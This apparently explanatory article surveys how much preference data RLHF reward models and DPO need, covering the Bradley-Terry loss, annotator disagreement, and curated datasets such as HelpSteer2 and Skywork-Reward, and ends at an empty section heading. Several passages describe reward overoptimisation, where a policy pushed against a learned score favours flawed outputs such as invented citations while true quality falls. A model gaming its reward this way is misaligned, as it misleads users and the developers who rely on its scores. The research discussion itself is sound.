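# How much preference data is enough, and what small curated datasets leave unspecified

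## What is preference data, and what would count as enough of it?

Preference data is a collection of judgements about which of two answers to the same request is better. Developers use it in the later stages of training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers that people wrote. Many qualities that users want in an answer, such as tact or the right level of detail, are hard to write down as rules, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Training on these judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

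Developers usually train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and then use the scores to improve the language model. They have trained some good reward models on about ten thousand preference judgements and others on tens of millions. Whether ten thousand is enough depends on what the developer will do with the scores.

### Collecting comparisons

A comparison, or preference pair, consists of one prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator chose the second answer, perhaps for the correct name, perhaps for the caveat or the fuller sentences. The label would be the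 same whichever reason applied. It also marks the chosen response only as better than the other, and both may be wrong, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook.

What a dataset's size means depends on how the data was collected. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The number of comparisons can therefore overstate how much separate evidence a dataset holds, and the number of distinct prompts (33,000 in this case) is often more informative.

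For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers to converse with a model and pick one of two replies at every turn. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. The team dropped the weakest preferences and reduced the rest to binary labels that left out their strength. Labels can also come from another language model or, in mathematics, from a program that pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one.

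### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a base model (a pretrained, often instruction-tuned language model), remove its final layer and attach a new one that outputs a single number. They then need a rule connecting two scores to one label. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B),

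P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any score gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The loss on this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the annotator chose A, and about 1.31 if the annotator chose B.

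| Score gap in favour of A | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss, so the best gap depends on how divided the labels are. If 73% of annotators prefer A, a gap of 1 minimises the expected loss, and a larger gap would increase it.

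The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so comparisons within prompts cannot establish whether a good answer to one question deserves a higher score than a good answer to another. Developers commonly fix the zero point by convention. A more serious problem is underspecification, in which many reward models fit the same pairs equally well but disagree on new inputs.

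### Using the score

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling. The policy, meaning the language model that writes the responses, produces N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters do not change, but its output does, and researchers measure the size of the change with the KL divergence: the average, over responses from the optimised policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. For best-of-N, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, computed it as

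KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 1.8 for N = 16 and about 8.0 for N = 8,192. If u is a response's rank among all possible responses, scaled from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), then keeping the best of N multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses gives the formula. Because N enters through a logarithm, going from 16 samples to 8,192 adds only about 6 units of divergence, though it takes 512 times as much computation.

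Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value. If a model has only two possible answers, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however many samples one draws. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to give the same response twice, as with long free-form answers.

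Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. In their work on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the policy it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average the second term is a KL penalty. It preserves some variety in the responses, and it discourages the policy from producing text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where the scores are least trustworthy. Practice differs on how much it matters: Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it. Nor is a unit of KL the same amount of optimisation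 everywhere, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more of it than best-of-N for a comparable gain in score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has a known solution: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward yields β·log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses. Substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

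loss = −log σ(β·log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β·log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

In DPO, the policy learns from the comparisons in one step, and the log-ratio serves as an implicit reward. This removes the need for a separate reward model, but the policy still depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that DPO and related methods also deteriorate when optimized too far.

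All of these methods shift the policy towards responses that were rare before, so it matters which model wrote the responses in the dataset. Comparisons are on-policy when the current version of the policy wrote both responses, and off-policy when the responses came from other models or earlier versions. Lambert notes that people also use "on-policy" more loosely, for data from the same family of models. Bai and colleagues collected on-policy data by retraining their policies roughly every week for five weeks and having crowdworkers use the new versions, which produced 22,000 further comparisons. The resulting reward model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly when the responses came from the initial model, 70% when they came from best-of-N sampling and 67% when they came from the retrained policies. Better responses are harder to tell apart, and a dataset of only early, weaker responses contains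 few examples of the distinctions needed to compare later ones.

### Why annotators disagree

Labellers often disagree, which limits what any amount of data can achieve. Ouyang and colleagues report that the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time on two-way choices, where chance agreement would be 50%. A second group, who had supplied none of the training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs. Bai and colleagues, who did not select crowdworkers for agreement, found that their own judgements matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time.

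Some of this is inconsistency within one person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. The sample is small and the responses drew on participants' personal details, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks. Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall verdict.

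Most disagreement, however, does not seem to be error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair, and found substantial conflict in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. It then classified the causes in a sample of these pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences of taste over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%. The standard training recipe handles such disagreement badly. Reward models gave divided pairs score gaps much like those for unanimous pairs, even when they were trained on every individual label and not just the majority vote.

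Published agreement figures need careful reading for the same reason. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of about ten thousand prompts with two responses each, raised Cohen's kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The steps *HelpSteer2* lists include collecting up to five annotations per response and keeping the three that agreed most. When Zhang and colleagues restored the samples excluded for high disagreement and converted the ratings into preferences, they measured a kappa of 0.389. The larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has 40,476 samples and a kappa of 0.890. In *TaP* (2025), language models used as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, much more often than the human annotators did in the same test, but models with similar training may share the same biases.

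Disagreement also limits pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Suppose two annotators drawn from the same population agree 73% of the time. If the level of disagreement is the same for every pair, about 84% of annotators favour the majority choice on each, so a perfect reward model would match about 84% of individual labels. If some pairs are unanimous and the rest split annotators evenly, the maximum is 73%. More comparisons can bring a reward model closer to the maximum but cannot raise it.

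### Three meanings of "enough"

A dataset may be enough in the sense that a model trained on it can predict held-out labels. To test this, the developer sets aside some comparisons, trains on the rest and measures pairwise accuracy on those set aside. By this standard, returns diminish early. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and gained only about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy from each doubling. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, approached the accuracy of a single human.

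A dataset may also count as enough if a reward model trained on it scores well on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test pairs that someone else assembled. This is a harder test because the prompts and responses come from different sources, but the reward model still only has to choose between existing texts. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it stands in for the quality of the policy, which stands in for what people want.

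The most demanding standard is that the learned scores remain a good guide when a policy is optimised against them. Researchers distinguish the proxy reward, which is the learned score, from the gold reward, a better measure such as fresh human judgements or a stronger reward model. The data is enough if the gold reward keeps rising as the policy is trained to increase the proxy, and not enough if the gold reward stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on how hard the developer intends to optimise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that achievable performance grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

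A dataset can pass the held-out test and fail under optimisation because the test and the optimiser sample responses differently. Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw, such as an invented citation, that the reward model scores above everything else. About 0.2% of held-out pairs will contain such a response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. A flawed response will appear among the samples on about 1.6% of prompts with best-of-16 and on more than 99.9% with best-of-8,192, and it will be selected whenever it appears.

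Real cases look similar, if less tidy. Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies against an earlier version of their reward model and found that summaries improved at first, then got worse, until the model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. This was not the version that came close to human accuracy, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a more controlled test, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised policies against one and scored the results with the other. The two reward models agreed closely early in policy training and then diverged, with the second giving lower scores. Both halves came from the same crowdworkers and language models, so the reward models could share errors that no such split would reveal, and the measured gap probably understates the true one.

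## How far does a small curated dataset get?

The first preference datasets could be small because each served a single task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. With 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. A chat assistant has to handle almost any request, so datasets grew. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons and added 1.5 million from public sources.

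| Year | Work | Comparisons | What people compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | Clips of an agent's behaviour |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | Summaries of Reddit posts |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | About 118,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness | Chat replies |
| 2023 | *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 from Meta; 2,919,326 with public datasets | Mostly chat replies and forum answers |

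These projects differed on how much checking a label needs. Bai and colleagues hoped that collecting a large and varied dataset would be as good a use of effort as closely checking a smaller one. Meta set aside millions of third-party example answers, which a model learns to imitate, and got better results from 27,540 of its own. But it kept collecting comparisons because the accuracy of its reward models was still rising. In 2024 several groups tested whether a few carefully checked comparisons would work as well as a large set.

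### HelpSteer2 and its successors

NVIDIA built *HelpSteer2* from 10,681 prompts, over 95% of them from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on the site ShareGPT. The team removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because it could not expect its annotators to judge them. It sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them and gave the most complex prompts double weight. Each prompt has two responses from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models.

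At least three people rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The team kept only the three closest ratings, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others, and then dropped about 10% of the samples because the ratings still varied too widely. The final dataset leaves out about half of all the annotations. It has three for each of 21,362 responses, or about 64,000, so annotators probably supplied well over 100,000 to produce what the paper describes as ten thousand pairs.

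The reward model learned to predict the five ratings directly. NVIDIA tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard (where the difference between responses is subtle), Safety, and Reasoning (mathematics and code). A reward model built on NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 scored 92.0, the highest on the leaderboard in June 2024.

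Comparing datasets on the same base model is a fairer test of the data. With Meta's Llama 3 70B as the base, training on HelpSteer2 gave a score of 88.8, compared with 79.1 for Open Assistant, another public dataset, and 73.9 for Anthropic's much larger helpful-and-harmless data. The original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, gave 66.1. More careful labelling is probably not the only reason for HelpSteer2's lead, since it also contains responses from newer and stronger models, and the team reused its HelpSteer2 training settings for the other datasets.

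The HelpSteer2 team partly credited the ratings, which carry more information than a simple choice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested this with matched data in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The annotators had also chosen between the two responses to each prompt and marked the preferred one as slightly better, better or much better. The team dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely and the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero, and kept 7,118 pairs.

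On Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and a standard Bradley-Terry model trained on the choices scored 91.5. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, raised the Bradley-Terry score to 92.7, so the data format made little difference once training accounted for strength. Training on the ratings first and then the choices gave 93.7, and a further adjustment to the model's weights raised that to 94.1. Preference strength also helped in *ResponseRank* (2025), where a method that inferred it from annotator agreement matched the RewardBench 2 score of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs.

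HelpSteer2 doesn't cover code or languages other than English. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, added both, along with science and engineering, and is about four times as large. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA combined the two datasets with generated pairs to make a training set of 82,000 pairs.

### Filtering a larger pool

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pooled about 378,000 preference pairs from seven public datasets and kept 81,973. Four of the datasets, which supplied 93% of the pool, came from Magpie, a series in which language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, had scored five responses to each Magpie prompt. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

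For each Magpie pair, the team averaged the two ArmoRM scores. It kept the top 30% of pairs in mathematics, the top 30% in code and the top 10% of everything else. Before ranking the pairs, it subtracted a small amount from the scores of weaker models' responses, because ArmoRM often scored an 8-billion-parameter model above 70-billion-parameter models. The team chose these amounts by hand and did not search for the best values. Half of the Magpie pairs it kept were in mathematics.

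The safety pairs came from WildGuardMix, which contains both refusals and compliant answers to harmful and harmless prompts. The team marked refusals as preferred for harmful prompts and compliant answers as preferred for harmless ones. An early reward model ranked most of the straightforward pairs correctly, so the team dropped them and used the adversarial ones. Training on all the adversarial pairs reduced general accuracy by more than it improved safety, so the team kept only those that its earlier reward model had ranked correctly. This protected overall accuracy but removed the safety cases that the model had ranked incorrectly.

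The remaining pairs came from HelpSteer2 and OffsetBias. The rejected responses in OffsetBias look well made but contain specific errors. Liu and colleagues then trained the same two base models on the filtered set, the full pool and Preference 700K, which the RLHFlow project assembled from other public datasets.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: overall | Llama 3.1 8B: Chat-Hard | Gemma 2 27B: overall | Gemma 2 27B: Chat-Hard |
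|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 67.3 | 88.1 | 71.7 |
| Full pool, 378K | 91.8 | 84.5 | 92.6 | 87.5 |
| Filtered set, 80K | 92.5 | 87.3 | 93.8 | 91.4 |

The 80K set scored highest overall with both models, but filtering the 378K pool down to 80K added only 0.7 and 1.2 points. Replacing the 700K mixture with the unfiltered pool had already added 4.9 and 4.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the choice of source datasets, and most of that gain was in Chat-Hard. The 700K mixture did best on ordinary Chat. The filtering result is still useful to developers because it means nearly 300,000 of the pooled pairs added nothing to the benchmark score.

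The set is still in use. *RightDiff* (2026) drew on it to train a reward model that writes out the differences between two responses before judging them. The team that built the set later used tens of millions of pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2.

### Why fewer pairs can work better

Label noise is the usual explanation. Suppose that annotators flip a fraction p of their labels at random. If the true probability of preferring response A is P, the labels will favour A with probability

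p + (1 − 2p)P.

If each label has a 30% chance of being flipped (p = 0.3), a response with a true score lead of 3 wins about 68% of labeled comparisons instead of 95%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels would learn a gap of about 0.76. A true gap of 1 would shrink to about 0.37. The better response still gets the higher score, so the ranking is still correct with enough data, but large differences in quality look much smaller than they are.

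*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested this by flipping labels in four public datasets. With 30% flipped, 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best held-out accuracy, and the worst kept 79%. This measure understates the damage because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that peaked at 70% and kept 79% of that would be right only about 55% of the time. The models' predicted probabilities also moved towards 50%, as the formula implies.

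More data can compensate for random noise. When opinion on a pair is nearly even, randomly flipping a fraction p of the labels multiplies the number needed to find the majority view by roughly 1/(1 − 2p)², or about six at p = 0.3. Preference 700K is more than eight times the size of the Skywork set, so random errors would have to be very common to explain its lower score. Systematic errors are a more plausible cause, because collecting more data of the same kind repeats them. If annotators favour long answers regardless of quality, a model trained on a million of their labels will learn that preference more firmly than one trained on ten thousand.

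Pairs also differ in how informative a single label is. If 95% of annotators would prefer response A, one annotator's label will almost always match the majority, but if only 55% would, it will match little more often than a coin toss. Meta's helpfulness reward model for *Llama 2* ranked 80.7% of held-out pairs correctly when annotators had called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

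Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to filter preference data in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They calculated the mean squared error between a reward model's loss on a finite dataset and its expected loss. The error is lower when the score gaps between responses are larger and more consistent, so a small set of such pairs gives a more reliable training signal. In experiments on three open models, filtering by score gap improved both the reward models' accuracy and the policies trained against them.

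A dataset of obvious contrasts offers little help in ranking the closely matched responses of an improved policy, so wider gaps are not always better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping close pairs and training on them differently. To keep its generated pairs from being too easy, the *Nemotron-Cascade* team had a weaker model write the good response and a stronger model write the bad one, for instance by giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. Shen and colleagues found that pairs with markedly different texts had little benefit over random pairs for models of a billion parameters or more, although texts can differ in wording without differing much in quality. The Skywork team selected its Magpie pairs by average score, which left in a wide range of gaps.

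The match between the data and the task may matter more than either noise or gaps. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, adding data from the same source raised held-out accuracy by as much as 4.7 percentage points per doubling, but often left RewardBench scores unchanged or lowered them. At every size, UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, gave the best results in Chat, Anthropic's data in Reasoning, and SafeRLHF in Safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's data. Developers can also keep every pair and give more weight to those that help with a chosen target, such as specialist questions, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does.

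### Small datasets in direct preference optimisation

Curation matters in DPO too, where the comparisons train the policy directly. In *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on random subsets of three public datasets, from 20% to 100% of each, and repeated every run three times. They measured improvement on the MT-Bench benchmark as the percentage of wins against the original model minus the percentage of losses.

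| Dataset | Pairs | Best improvement | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 7,560 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Questions and answers, smaller set | 12,900 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Questions and answers, larger set | 63,600 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| All three combined | 84,060 | 19.1 | 15.4 |

At its best, the small conversational set came close to one eight times its size, but its average was lower. Results on the smaller sets also depended more on which examples a run drew. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so differences of a point or so mean little. The result for the combined data is stronger evidence. That set contains only a third more pairs than the largest single set, yet the best improvement more than doubled, so variety seems to have helped more than volume. Even with the combined data, performance did not rise steadily, dipping at 60% before recovering.

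A deliberately selected subset can outperform the full dataset. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) selected 10% of UltraFeedback and got results 3 to 8 points better than with the full dataset on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model. Their theory is that noise shrinks the learned parameters towards zero, just as noisy labels shrink score gaps, and that choosing pairs with wide gaps counteracts this. If every remaining pair has a clear winner, though, nothing in the loss stops the parameters from growing indefinitely, so training needs regularisation or early stopping.

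The team estimated each pair's gap twice, once with a separate reward model and once with a small model trained with DPO on a sample of the data. The two estimates agreed only weakly, so the team ranked a pair highly only if both were wide. Training on only the top-ranked pairs saves time, but the developer first needs the full labelled dataset and a reward model to score it.

### What the base model and the benchmark contribute

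When a reward model scores well after training on ten thousand comparisons, some of its ability may come from the base model. The NVIDIA results make it possible to estimate how much.

| Starting model | Preference data added | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 73.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer2 ratings | 88.8 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | HelpSteer2 ratings | 92.0 |
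| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | HelpSteer2 ratings | 92.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | None; prompted to pick the better response | 84.0 |

Changing the data added 14.9 points with the base model held fixed, while changing the base model added 3 or 4 with the data held fixed. The data clearly matters, but Llama 3.1 70B Instruct already scored 84.0 before NVIDIA trained it on any ratings. That model had been through Meta's own post-training, and *HelpSteer2* notes that Meta reported using 10 million samples for fine-tuning and preference modelling in Llama 3. When a small dataset is added to such a model, the result also depends on the earlier preference data. The plain Llama 3 70B still reached 88.8 without that post-training, so a small dataset can do well on its own, at least when the base model is large.

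Older results also suggest that a larger reward model can make up for having less data. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for doubling the data. If those rates held, making the model ten times larger would improve accuracy about as much as collecting roughly forty times as many comparisons. This estimate is rough, because they measured the rates on a single task with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

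A plateau in accuracy does not mean that a dataset is sufficient. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the accuracy of a model with 125 million parameters rose from 60.4% to 64.8% as its share of the training data grew from 10% to 30%, then stayed near 65% as more data was added. The model was most likely too small to make use of the rest. *CDRRM* (2026) reports that a judge model given written criteria for each prompt stopped improving after about 3,000 examples, at a much higher accuracy. The paper argues that the criteria leave the judge less to learn.

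The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model reached 92.5 on RewardBench, but this does not establish that a large base model is unnecessary, because the model learned indirectly from comparisons outside its 80K training pairs. About 73% of those pairs took their labels from ArmoRM, which had been trained on other preference data and itself scored 90.8 on RewardBench.

The dataset's contents also resemble RewardBench. The team favoured mathematics and code, which make up the benchmark's Reasoning category, and the dataset's WildGuardMix pairs compare refusals with compliant answers, as the Safety category does. Some of its prompts matched prompts in RewardBench. Further filtering left 66,000 pairs and raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score to 96.3, but Liu and colleagues did not release the improved models, saying they could not tell whether the gain came from overfitting or a better reward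 signal.

Part of Skywork's lead in Chat-Hard may be due to GPT-4 having labelled some of the test. Wang and colleagues found that their best reward model scored 5.7 points below Skywork's in that category. It trailed by no more than 2.2 points on the subsets with human labels, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those with GPT-4 labels. The Skywork data includes pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, so Skywork's reward model may have learned some preferences particular to GPT-4.

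HelpSteer2's lead also depends on the choice of test. RewardBench has an optional fifth category, Prior Sets, drawn from older preference datasets. NVIDIA reported it separately and left it out of the overall score. In this category, the Llama 3 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 66.5, the lowest of the four that NVIDIA trained from that base, while the one trained on Anthropic's data scored 68.8. The gaps are small, and the category draws partly on Anthropic's data, but HelpSteer2's lead of nearly 15 points disappeared on this test.

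Training a policy is a more direct test of whether the data is enough. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with REINFORCE, and its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. The gain depended heavily on the reinforcement learning algorithm, since PPO, a standard but more complex choice, reached only 58.6 with the same reward model. The REINFORCE policy's responses were also about 27% longer on another benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and the team cautions that it may be too weak to assess such responses properly. The training prompts came from HelpSteer2, so the policy was trained only on the kinds of request that the annotators had judged.

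## What do millions of comparisons add?

Before 2025, a larger preference dataset did not reliably produce a better reward model. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 2.4 million proprietary pairs, averaged 67.1 on seven benchmarks, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on about 80,000 pairs, averaged 69.1. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports both scores along with the team's own attempt to combine scale with curation. In the same year, a team at Alibaba trained reward models on 15 million pairs built from votes on an internet forum. The two teams seem to disagree about whether more data helps a reward model predict people's tastes.

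### Relabelling 40 million public pairs

The Skywork team collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote the prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs, and over 95% of the pairs are in English. Requests for information and coding questions make up 73% of the pool, creative writing 4% and role play 0.4%. The team kept 26 million pairs and trained eight reward models on them with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

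Stage 1 of the curation covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds, starting from the team's earlier 80K set. For each pair, language models first described the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what the user probably wanted, and how to judge the two responses. Human annotators then checked the label. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but made the final judgement themselves. The team used these human-verified pairs, called gold in the paper, to test the reward models, which it trained on a separate set labelled by language models.

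In each round, the team tested the current reward model on the human-verified pairs and searched the unverified pool for pairs similar to those it found difficult. If p is the probability that the model gave to the human choice, the number of similar pairs retrieved was

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5.

A wrong answer therefore added eight new pairs, a correct answer with low confidence (p = 0.6) added four, and a correct answer with high confidence (p = 0.9) added one. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt. Each model answered repeatedly, and the team combined each model's answers before combining the results across models.

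Stage 2 processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. The language models judged a pair again only if the best reward model from Stage 1 disagreed with its existing label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a further check. A pair stayed in the dataset only if its original label matched this model's choice and that of either the language models or the best Stage 1 reward model.

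Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at 10 to 70 cents each. That pace implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human judgements, about as many as HelpSteer2 needed for its ten thousand pairs. The dataset is thousands of times larger than HelpSteer2, but the additional labels come from models that imitate a similar number of human judgements.

### What curation contributed

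The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the previous best open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. To separate the effect of curation from that of size, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs accumulated by each round of Stage 1, with different amounts of checking. The scores below are averages over six of the benchmarks.

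| Pairs accumulated by | No curation | Automatic filtering only | Human-guided filtering | Human-guided filtering plus flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Without curation, more data barely helped. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in Stage 2 produced a model no better than the one trained on the starting set. Pooling the public datasets did not help either. A reward model trained on all of them averaged 68.9 on the seven benchmarks, while one trained on a single mixture from the OLMo 2 project averaged 69.4.

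With curation, the early pairs added the most per pair. Stage 1 raised the six-benchmark average from 71.0 to 79.0 with fewer than a million pairs, and the final model, trained on 26 million pairs, averages about 86. The later 25 million pairs therefore added about 7 points, although the two scores come from different versions of the dataset. When trained on an early 16-million-pair version, the 8-billion-parameter model passed the previous best open model after only 1.8% of the data, or about 290,000 pairs. Those pairs had already been through the full pipeline, so a developer could not expect the same result from 290,000 unchecked public pairs.

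The quality of the human checking mattered too. In a test on the first round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model's score by 0.4 points, which is too small to count as a gain because the three batches of pairs used in the test differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling. The improvement was 1.1 points when annotators also had descriptions of each pair, and 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol with search engines and language models. In a related test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points.

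Many of the discarded labels were useful once reversed, because a reliably wrong label is as informative as a reliably right one. Training on the flipped pairs raised scores in every round. People whom the team asked to judge a sample of Stage 2 pairs agreed with the label on 86% of the pairs the filter kept, and with the reversed label on 92% of those it flipped.

If those rates held for all 26 million kept pairs and 14 million discarded ones, about 40% of the original labels would be wrong by the annotators' standard. This estimate is rough, and Liu and colleagues caution that some discarded pairs were probably sound. Random errors at that rate would multiply the number of labels needed by roughly 25 to 30, so 12 million uncurated pairs would still be as informative as about 400,000 clean ones. That should have been enough for a visible improvement, but there was none, which suggests that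 the public labels share systematic errors.

The team also tested how well the language models that had labelled the data could judge responses themselves. Together they averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model. They did better on questions with a correct answer, while the reward model did better on human preferences. Much of the value of the 26 million pairs may therefore come from transferring the judgement of many large models to one small enough to score every response during training.

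Policies trained against the new reward model also improved. Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on example answers averaged 33.2 on four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning against the older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model lowered this average to 31.6, while training against the new one raised it to 40.9. Language models judged the responses, so these scores do not directly measure how much people would prefer the new ones.

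### Learning from forum votes

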